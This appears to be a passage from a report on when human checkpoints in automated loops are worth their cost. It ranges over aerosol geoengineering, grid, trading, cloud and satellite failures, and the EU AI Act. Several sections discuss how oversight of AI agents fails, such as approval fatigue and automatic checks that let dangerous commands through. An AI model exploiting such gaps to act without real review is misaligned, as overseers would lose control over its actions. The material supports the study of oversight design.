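In *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives*, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017) used a detailed climate model with very high greenhouse gas emissions and gave a controller the task of keeping three temperature measures at their 2020 levels until 2099. Each measure is an average of temperature over the Earth's surface, weighted differently by latitude.

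| Target | Weight at latitude ψ | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| T₀, global average | 1 | Warming anywhere |
| T₁, difference between north and south | sin ψ | More warming in the north than in the south |
| T₂, difference between equator and poles | ½(3 sin²ψ − 1) | More warming near the poles than in the tropics |

Carbon dioxide raises the global average temperature, warms the north more than the south, and warms the poles more than the equator. Injecting aerosols near the equator can lower the global average, but it tends to cool the north more than the south, which can shift tropical rainfall. It also leaves some of the extra warming at the poles. The team therefore gave the controller four injection sites, at 15° and 30° north and south.

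After each simulated year, the controller sets the optical depth of the particle layer for the next one, a measure of how strongly the layer blocks sunlight. For the global average, the rule is

next year's optical depth = forecast + 0.028 × e(j) + 0.028 × [e(1) + … + e(j)]

Here e(j) is the temperature in year j minus the target. The forecast rises by 0.011 a year to keep up with the expected warming. The second term depends on the latest error and the third on the sum of all errors so far, so a persistent error produces a growing correction. If the first year is 0.2°C too warm, these two terms add up to 0.0112, which the team estimates would cool the planet by about 0.06°C. If the second year is also 0.2°C too warm, they add up to 0.0168, enough for about 0.09°C of cooling. The rules for the other two targets are similar, and a final step converts the results into tonnes of sulphur dioxide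 at each site.

In the model, the controller stayed close to its targets. The root-mean-square error over 80 years was 0.19°C for T₀, 0.06°C for T₁ and 0.04°C for T₂. In the last year it injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, almost three times as much as Pinatubo released.

The controller did this even though the forecast was poor. The team had based the forecast on ten-year test runs, which were too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much, so they expected to need far more sulphur dioxide in the south than the controller used. The feedback compensated for this mistake, so no one could have detected it from the temperatures alone.

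The controller had no targets for rainfall or individual seasons. Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level. At high latitudes the particles cool mainly in summer, when there is sunlight to reflect, so the controller met its yearly targets by making summers too cool and leaving winters too warm. September Arctic sea ice grew beyond its 2020 extent.

### GLENS and ARISE

Tilmes and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment 20 times for the Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS) because chance variations in the weather can affect a single simulation (*CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project*, 2018). Richter, Visioni and colleagues then designed a more plausible set of simulations, ARISE, with a newer version of the model (*Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*, 2022). They considered the emissions in GLENS too high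 and thought its last two decades probably exaggerated the risks.

| | GLENS | ARISE |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Very high | Moderate |
| Start of injections | 2020 | 2035 |
| Temperature target | 2020 level | About 1.5°C above pre-industrial |
| Number of runs | 20 | 10 |
| Main injection latitudes | 30° north and 30° south | 15° south |

On average, the ARISE runs stayed very close to all three targets, injecting about 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2069. Over most of the globe, the yearly temperature was within 0.5°C of the goal. Rainfall again decreased overall. Northern South America, South Africa and the northern tip of Australia became drier, while India became wetter than in 2020–2039.

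The two experiments used the same kind of controller with the same three types of target, but the injections went to very different places. Richter and colleagues could not say how much of the difference came from the new model and how much from the lower emissions. Injection latitudes have also differed considerably between controllers in other climate models. The Royal Society adds that some of these controllers rely on test runs that show how the model responds to injections, and that nobody has such information for the real planet.

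### Effects that take decades to detect

Reviewing each change for a month would add little delay, because the planet's temperature takes years to respond. The reviewer's main problem would be a lack of information. In the first year of ARISE, injections totaled roughly 1 million tonnes. By the Royal Society's figures, that amount would cool the planet by about 0.1°C, less than the typical yearly error in the simulation by Kravitz and colleagues. A warm year might mean that the particles were less effective than expected, or it might be a natural fluctuation, and the controller would respond the same way in either case.

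Regional effects are harder still to detect. The Royal Society compared temperatures in Beijing across four simulations with the same emissions and injection strategy, which differed only in natural variability. Over ten-year periods, Beijing warmed in some simulations and cooled in others, both before and after the injections began. Rainfall varies even more. If a country had a severe drought five years after the injections started, neither the country nor the operators could show whether the particles were responsible. The Royal Society expects that it might take decades to detect the effect on surface temperatures with confidence.

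After a volcanic eruption, operators might pause the injections to avoid cooling the planet too much, but they would have trouble separating the volcano's effect from their own. They would also need good measurements of the stratosphere, and the Royal Society warns of coming gaps in satellite coverage.

### What would happen if the injections stopped

If people stopped the injections suddenly, the planet would warm quickly towards the temperature it would have had without them. Researchers call this termination shock. According to Parker and Irvine, it would happen only if the particles were masking a lot of warming, the injections ended suddenly, and they did not resume for many months or longer.

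The estimate of how fast the warming would happen is based on climate models' response to a sudden change in the energy the Earth absorbs. About a quarter of the eventual temperature change comes within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. The table applies the ten-year figure to different amounts of masked warming. It also shows how long a gradual phase-out would take at 0.2°C per decade, the fastest warming in an optimistic emissions scenario.

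| Warming masked by the particles | Extra warming in the decade after a sudden stop | Length of a gradual phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | 1°C | 100 years |
| 4.7°C, about the level in 2099 in the simulation by Kravitz and colleagues | 2.4°C | 235 years |

This warming would add to any warming that greenhouse gases were causing at the time. For comparison, the fastest warming in a very high emissions scenario is about 0.5°C per decade. The rebound could also be faster than the table suggests, because the Royal Society expects the climate to return close to its unmasked state in one to two decades. If that took only one decade, the extra warming would be almost twice the figure in the middle column. Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) warn that a sudden stop could cause the abrupt loss of thousands of species, catastrophic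 weather and potentially many human deaths.

Parker and Irvine set the threshold for termination shock at 0.2°C of extra warming per decade. By that standard, people could safely stop adding particles all at once if the particles were masking no more than about 0.4°C of warming. In the simulation by Kravitz and colleagues, the planet would have warmed by almost 0.06°C a year without the particles, so a controller that held the temperature constant would reach 0.4°C of masked warming in about seven years. If the underlying warming were 0.2°C per decade, it would take 20 years. People could therefore lose the ability to stop suddenly and safely before they knew how the particles were affecting particular regions.

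### Whether a backup would be ready

Parker and Irvine nevertheless consider termination shock much less likely than earlier researchers had assumed. Particles would remain in the stratosphere for months after the last flight, and the oceans would take time to warm, so operators would have at least several months to resume the injections. Satellites, by comparison, could come close enough to collide within days of losing the ability to manoeuvre. SRM360's *What is termination shock* gives a limit of a year or two for restarting a large programme.

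A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so a physical attack would be unlikely to destroy them all. A cyberattack might disable the whole system at once, but any country with spare aircraft could take over. Parker and Irvine assume a new fleet would cost $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to operate. The $50 billion would exceed 1% of the combined output of the 20 largest economies only if that output fell from about $62 trillion to below $5 trillion. Therefore, only a disaster such as a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic would be likely to stop the injections for long. The rapid warming that followed would make it harder for the survivors to recover.

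In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon replies that this plan requires states and companies to cooperate for decades or centuries. Spreading a programme over many countries helps only if each can run it alone. If China made the drones, Russia the nozzles and Canada the monitoring equipment, a disaster in any one of them could stop the whole programme. McKinnon also expects backup fleets to start an arms race, because whoever had the only working fleet would gain enormous power and so have a reason to sabotage the others.

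The sabotage argument is speculative, since an attacker whose own fleet failed to take over would suffer from the warming too. McKinnon's doubts about cooperation are harder to dismiss. States have failed to take measures against climate change that they could easily afford, so they might not maintain a backup even though it would cost little. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that people might not build a robust system just because they could, and cite the failure to protect New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant from flooding.

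A backup fleet might also go unused for decades. Countries could test their fleets by taking turns doing the injections, as the two controllers did in the commercial cooling trials, but this would require even more cooperation.

### Who could stop the programme

Backups that protect against an accidental stop would also make it harder to stop deliberately. Parker and Irvine conclude that if several countries could inject particles, no single country could end the programme. They see this as a protection, but acknowledge that people seriously harmed by the particles might be unable to stop the injections, especially if they were poor or had little political influence.

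A country might try to stop another country's aerosol injections by technical means. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, discuss releasing something that warms the planet, or neutralising the particles. The threat might deter a country from starting injections on its own, but it could also increase political tension. Suddenly neutralising the particles of a large programme could cause the same rapid warming as any other abrupt stop.

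### Targets, limits and an exit plan

People would have to decide whether and when to start, how much to cool the planet, and by what method. *Scenarios for modeling solar radiation modification* (MacMartin, Visioni and colleagues, 2022) shows that even the temperature target involves a trade-off. More cooling would reduce the risk of rising seas, but less would limit acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. A controller could hold the temperature people chose, but it could not make that choice for them. Kravitz and colleagues wrote that they were not qualified to decide which climate objectives mattered most.

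People could also cap the total cooling at about 0.4°C, which would preserve the option of stopping at once. Parker and Irvine note that even half a degree can make a significant difference to heat waves, coral reefs and tropical farming, so such a programme could still be useful. But if emissions continued, the planet would start warming again once the controller reached the cap, and governments would be under pressure to raise it. Without a cap, the controller in the simulations kept increasing the injections as greenhouse gases accumulated.

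An exit plan would need to lower greenhouse gas concentrations as well as phase out the flights. If concentrations stayed high, even a slow phase-out would eventually expose people to all the warming that the particles had masked. Parker and Irvine cite a proposal to make large-scale carbon dioxide removal part of any programme and include it in the cost.

In *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, Malm (2022) challenges the "rationalist-optimist" view that society would use the time to cut emissions and then stop the injections. The United Nations advisers also warn that masking the warming could weaken the incentives to reach net zero. McKinnon thinks political leaders have been too short-sighted about the environment for anyone to assume they would govern such a programme well, and argues that planning should start from the worst cases.

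Political decisions might also have to come well before the scientific evidence. MacMartin and colleagues expect that an unauthorised programme would lead to a crisis within months or about a year, before anyone could detect its cooling effect.

### Research and governance since 2025

The technology is still at the research stage. The US defence research agency DARPA helped fund both GLENS and the simulations by Kravitz and colleagues. In 2025 two British public funders, the Natural Environment Research Council and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced money for research on reflecting sunlight, according to the Science Media Centre's *Royal Society Report*. The Royal Society believes this funding has put the UK at the forefront of the field.

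Governance is less advanced. Parson and Keith (2024) reported that many bodies were calling for more research and for consultation on governing the technology. In October 2025 the Royal Society found that international discussions were still at an early stage and that few countries had begun national ones. It considers international governance essential because injecting aerosols in only one hemisphere, or only near the equator, could greatly change tropical rainfall. It also recommends that governments treat the method as, at best, a supplement to cutting emissions.

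## What the cases share and what human checkpoints cost

The table compares the seven cases. The stock market has two rows because the flash crash and Knight Capital's losses unfolded differently. "Est." marks an estimate or an assumption.

| Case | One cycle of the loop | From fault to serious harm | Time people needed | What stopped the harm | What people were left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
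| Google's cooling | 5 minutes | Tens of minutes for a poor setting (est.) | 2 minutes per decision (est.) | No serious harm reported | Operating limits, and when to override |
| Iberian grid | Under a second for relays, up to minutes for other controls | 84 seconds | 30 seconds per reactor (est.) | Nothing, and the grid collapsed | Which reactors to connect and which plants to start |
| Flash crash | Under a second for fast traders, 1 minute for the selling program | 13 minutes | Longer than the crash lasted (est.) | Probably a five-second automatic pause | The size and pace of the sale beforehand, and which trades to cancel afterwards |
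| Knight Capital | Under a second (est.) | Minutes, at an average loss of $10 million a minute | 45 minutes | Staff stopped the program | When to switch the program off |
| Amazon's cloud | Seconds to minutes (est.) | Immediate | 50 minutes to find the cause, 2 hours 37 minutes to restore the records | Manual repair | What to repair first and which automation to switch off |
| Starlink | About 10 minutes | 2.5 days if all satellites lost control (est.) | 1 minute to 2 hours per manoeuvre (est.) | Automatic manoeuvres | The risk threshold, and agreements with other operators |
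| AI agents | Seconds (est.) | Immediate if the action is irreversible | 8–12 seconds per request in one test | A user's refusal or an automatic check | Permissions, plans and high-stakes actions |
| Aerosols (proposed) | 1 year | Months to years after a sudden stop (est.) | A month per review, decades to detect regional effects (est.) | Nobody operates such a system | Whether to start, how much to cool, and how to end |

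In most of these cases, people made their main decisions before the loop ran or after it failed. They set Google's temperature limits and Starlink's risk threshold in advance, and they repaired Amazon's records and cancelled the worst trades afterwards. The Spanish grid instead relied on operators to choose and connect reactors during a disturbance that lasted less than 90 seconds.

Several failures also involved protective measures that made sense for one machine or firm but harmed the whole system. Spanish relays disconnected power plants, Amazon's failover removed healthy servers, and trading firms' private stops removed buyers from a falling market. A person reviewing any one of these actions might well have approved it, because the damage came from many of them happening together.

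Closed loops fail less often than the famous failures suggest. Starlink recorded 22 failures in 207,152 manoeuvres, or about 0.01%. Google's system makes about 105,000 decisions a year at each site, but neither Google nor Amazon has published a failure rate for its automation. Successful human checkpoints also go unrecorded, because an operator who refuses a bad command leaves no accident to investigate. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people lose the chance to intervene than of how often this causes harm.

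### How intervention points are lost

| What goes wrong | Cases | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Iberian grid, flash crash, the deletion of Amazon's records | A faster automatic response, or more margin before harm begins |
| Too many decisions | Google's cooling, Amazon's address updates, Starlink, AI agents | Software that filters out routine decisions, or more staff |
| Fading attention | AI agents | An automatic check, or frequent practice at finding faults |
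| Missing information, tools or authority | Iberian grid, Knight Capital, Amazon, Starlink, aerosols | Better measurements, tested repair tools and written permission to stop |
| Harm from stopping | Iberian grid, Knight Capital, Starlink, aerosols | A fallback that keeps the system running |

Hiring more people helps mainly when there are too many decisions for the existing staff. The staffing calculation for the Starlink fleet showed that SpaceX could afford to have someone look at every manoeuvre. In Spain, extra operators could have connected several reactors at once, but each operator would still have needed time to choose and connect the first one. Extra reviewers are prone to approval fatigue too.

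Fading attention can leave people with too little time to intervene. In 2018 a self-driving car in the US struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react, though an operator who had been watching the road might not have needed the alert.

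Missing information can also look like a lack of time. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, but their screens did not show which program was making the trades. Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the failure to DynamoDB's DNS records. In both cases, clearer information would have shortened the failure more than a faster approval process would have. With aerosols, more time for each review would not reveal the regional effects sooner.

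### Comparing the design options

Designers can combine several of the options in the table, and most of the systems in the seven cases do.

| Option | Cost in speed and money | Faults it catches | Faults it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A person's time and a delay for every action | Harmful actions that a reviewer can recognise | Late corrections and careless approvals |
| Veto within a set time | A fixed delay, and someone on duty | Faults that a person notices before the deadline | Harmful actions that go ahead because nobody looked |
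| Operating limits | Some lost efficiency, and the work of writing the limits | Actions or conditions outside known bounds | Conflicting limits that leave no permitted action |
| Rate limits | Little in normal use, but a slower response to real emergencies | Faults that do more damage as changes accumulate | Necessary corrections that come too slowly |
| Automatic pauses | Nothing until triggered, then a halt to good actions as well as bad | Sudden, large movements in a measured quantity | A rush to act before the halt, and missing information for connected systems |
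| Staged release | Hours or days for each change | Faults that appear soon after a change | Delays to urgent repairs, and clashes between old and new versions |
| Manual fallback | Training, drills and spare equipment | Failure of the automation itself | Mistakes by people who are out of practice |

Approval and veto differ most when nobody answers, because a system that needs approval waits, while one that people can only veto goes ahead. Waiting is usually safer when an AI agent is about to delete files, but not when a satellite needs to move to avoid a collision. Starlink's arrangement already resembles a veto, because each satellite sends its plan to the ground before it moves and staff can order it to hold its course.

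A veto catches a fault only if someone reads the plan, though it seems to take less work because nobody has to click a button. If reviewers read one plan in ten and recognise 60% of the faults in those they read, they catch 6% of all faults.

Operating limits work only against dangers that someone has foreseen. In the commercial cooling trials, managers found it hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Rate limits require less foresight because they restrict how far a mistake can spread, whatever its cause. A rate limit would have contained Cloudflare's faulty deletion task even if nobody had imagined that error. If the system asks a person for permission to exceed the limit, it can still respond to a real emergency on a large scale, as long as there is time to ask.

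Staged release also limits the damage from unforeseen faults. If a company sends a change to 1% of its machines and waits an hour before continuing, a fault that appears within that hour affects only that 1%. Staged release would not have helped much with Amazon's race condition, which AWS attributed to an unlikely interaction between two Enactors. The software could have passed through every stage without that interaction occurring.

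Automatic pauses and manual fallbacks both depend on something safe happening when the main controller stops. Halting trading for five minutes is usually safe, because people can keep their shares until it resumes. A power grid has to keep balancing generation and consumption, so its operators need a second way to control it.

### When a checkpoint is worth its cost

A simple test compares what a checkpoint saves with what it costs. For each action, it pays when

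probability of a fault × chance of catching it × loss avoided > review cost + delay cost

Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty, a reviewer catches 60% of the faults, and each one caught saves $50,000. The checkpoint then saves an average of $30 per action (0.001 × 0.6 × $50,000). If review and delay cost $12 per action, the company gains $18. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the faults, the saving falls to $5 and the company loses $7. The checkpoint breaks even at a catch rate of 24%.

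Measured catch rates fall on both sides of that figure. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts flagged 44% of the errors researchers had planted. The table applies this result and two from the studies of coding agents to the example.

| Reviewers | Share of faults caught | Benefit per action | Gain or loss after $12 of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers approving an agent's commands | 13.6% | $6.80 | −$5.20 |
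| Programmers reviewing an agent's code | 39% | $19.50 | +$7.50 |
| Experts checking AI ratings | 44% | $22.00 | +$10.00 |

The experts also flagged 10% of the correct ratings. If each false alarm cost $50 to sort out, that rate would add about $5 to the cost of each action and halve the gain in the last row. The experts caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

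A reviewer also has to correct the fault after noticing it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. It assumes that 80% of the AI's flags are real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of those, so 100 flags lead to 64 corrections. If reviewers correct only 60%, the number falls to 48, and each correction takes a third more review time.

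In that simulation, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target when reviewers checked only flagged cases, even if they corrected every real error they saw. With ordinary review of unflagged cases added, 24 reached it, even if reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors. This is a reason to check some actions that an automatic filter has passed, although the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

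The test should count only the faults that other safeguards would miss. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands, the automatic check allowed 116, and the testers refused six of those. At the same rates in the $50,000 example, the check alone would be worth $44.50 per action, before its running costs, and adding a tester after it would be worth about 28 cents more.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of when Google should have kept its approval step. Suppose two minutes of an operator's time cost $2, the operator would catch 60% of bad decisions, and a serious cooling failure would cost $1 million. Ignoring the effects of delay, approval would save more than it cost if more than one in 300,000 of the AI's decisions would otherwise cause such a failure despite every other safeguard. At 288 decisions a day, that is about one every three years at each site. Google has not published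 the figures needed to tell whether its system fails less often than this.

### How long to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops a more detailed test in which the reviewer also chooses how long to look. The chance of finding an error within V minutes, if there is one, is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If q is the share of drafts with an error, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about q/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, where c is the time a missed error costs later and R is the time needed to fix one now. The first minute is therefore worth spending only if q is greater than

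κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is about nine minutes. The best checking time gets shorter as the AI improves, so 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error until the AI's own error rate falls below that level. In this model, a better AI at first saves time without making the finished work more reliable.

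Trusting drafts too much can take more time than it saves. If more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that was checking AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one model as the reviewer, so it does not show how people would behave.

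A company can also use the model to estimate how much evidence it needs before removing a checkpoint. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. In the $50,000 example, the checkpoint costs more than it saves when fewer than one action in 2,500 is faulty. Showing this would take about 7,500 actions in a row with no fault found, or about 12,500 if the reviewer catches only 60% of faults. Any change to the AI or its tasks could make the old evidence unreliable.

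### What the test leaves out

The test uses an average loss, which can mislead when the worst possible loss is extremely large or irreversible. In the example, the expected loss without a checkpoint is $50 per action. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a $1 trillion loss would raise it to $1,050. Nobody could estimate such a small probability from experience, so the calculation would depend almost entirely on a guess. For decisions such as starting a large aerosol programme, preserving the ability to stop safely makes more sense than relying on an average.

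Accountability is another reason to involve people. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the idea of "meaningful human control" to debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be responsible for a machine's decision to kill. The paper proposes letting AI act alone on routine tasks, requiring human supervision for moderate risks, and leaving the final decision to a person when the risk is high. But a person who lacks the time or information to judge a high-risk action can be blamed for approving it without having any real control. It may be fairer to hold a manager responsible for the operating limits, since the manager has time to study them.

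The test also doesn't account for who bears the costs and losses. The company running a loop pays for review, while its customers or the public may bear most of the loss from a failure. A checkpoint can therefore be worthwhile for society but unprofitable for the company, which is an argument for requiring it by law.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI used in areas such as education and criminal proceedings. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* says that providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

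- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. In the $50,000 example, the second reviewer would add $12 of benefit per action, just covering another $12 of costs. If both reviewers tended to miss the same errors, the second would add less.

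These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026. When it changed the dates, the European Union (2026) cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities' procedures.

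Annex III systems on the market before December 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

Article 14 is more practical than a rule that a person must approve every action. It requires that people have the information, authority and means to intervene, and it lets companies match the oversight to the risk. It does not explicitly mention time, although nobody can oversee a system effectively without enough of it. The duty to provide a safe stop is hard to apply to a system that is dangerous to stop, such as a satellite fleet. The Act covers AI, so it would probably not apply to conventional automation like Spain's protection relays or Amazon's Enactors, which did much of the damage in those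 two cases.

Critics doubt that the law can make people good at oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers have the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but that the bias also depends on motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system largely controls. A violation would also be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have chosen. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

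Johannes Walter of the German economic research institute ZEW makes a broader criticism in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, saying that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it. If companies drop other safeguards for that reason, adding a human reviewer could make a system less safe.

### Studies of human oversight

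In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether people would correct a discriminatory AI. They had 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

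Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination". Participants were paid according to how well the people they chose performed, with no reward for fairness. The experiment therefore shows how people oversee an AI when their employer's goal differs from the law's, which may be common. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

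Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
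|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, and the radiologists had little chance to learn this. But many of them could evidently have rated the images correctly without the bad advice, so the suggestions caused many of their errors. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's might reduce this effect, but each case would take longer.

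*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, on whether people and AI do better together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

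Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but people using the AI were right only 69% of the time. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

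AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so it is now more likely to outperform the person. That weakens the case for having a person make the final decision on every routine action. However, the experiments measured average performance, and a human checkpoint may be meant to prevent a rare disaster. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they reliably caught the worst mistakes. The analysis does not show whether people can do this.

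The experiments may also underestimate what trained reviewers can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the analysis included conditions in which participants learned whether their decisions had been right. When participants received this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together did about 0.3 standard deviations better than the stronger of the two alone. When participants received explanations but no feedback, the pair did about 0.3 standard deviations worse. The first estimate is very uncertain. No experiment varied the feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

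If feedback does help, reviewers will learn faster in some loops than in others. A trader sees the result of a decision within minutes, but someone approving aerosol injections might wait decades. Reviewers of rare faults also get little feedback, because they may never find out which harmful actions they approved.

AI can also make human review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check the documents in debt cases before a court rules against someone who has not responded. People using it spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by about five percentage points. They made 48% fewer errors when checking the debtor's address. The tool pointed people to the relevant passages, so they could verify its answer. People reviewing an agent's commands or a satellite's manoeuvre often have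 no equally quick way to check them.

Most of this research comes from controlled experiments with artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their daily work. Before the AI Act was adopted, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for tests of human oversight. A company could test its reviewers by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and counting how many they stopped at their normal workload. In the $50,000 example, reviewers who stopped fewer than 24% of errors would cost more than they saved.
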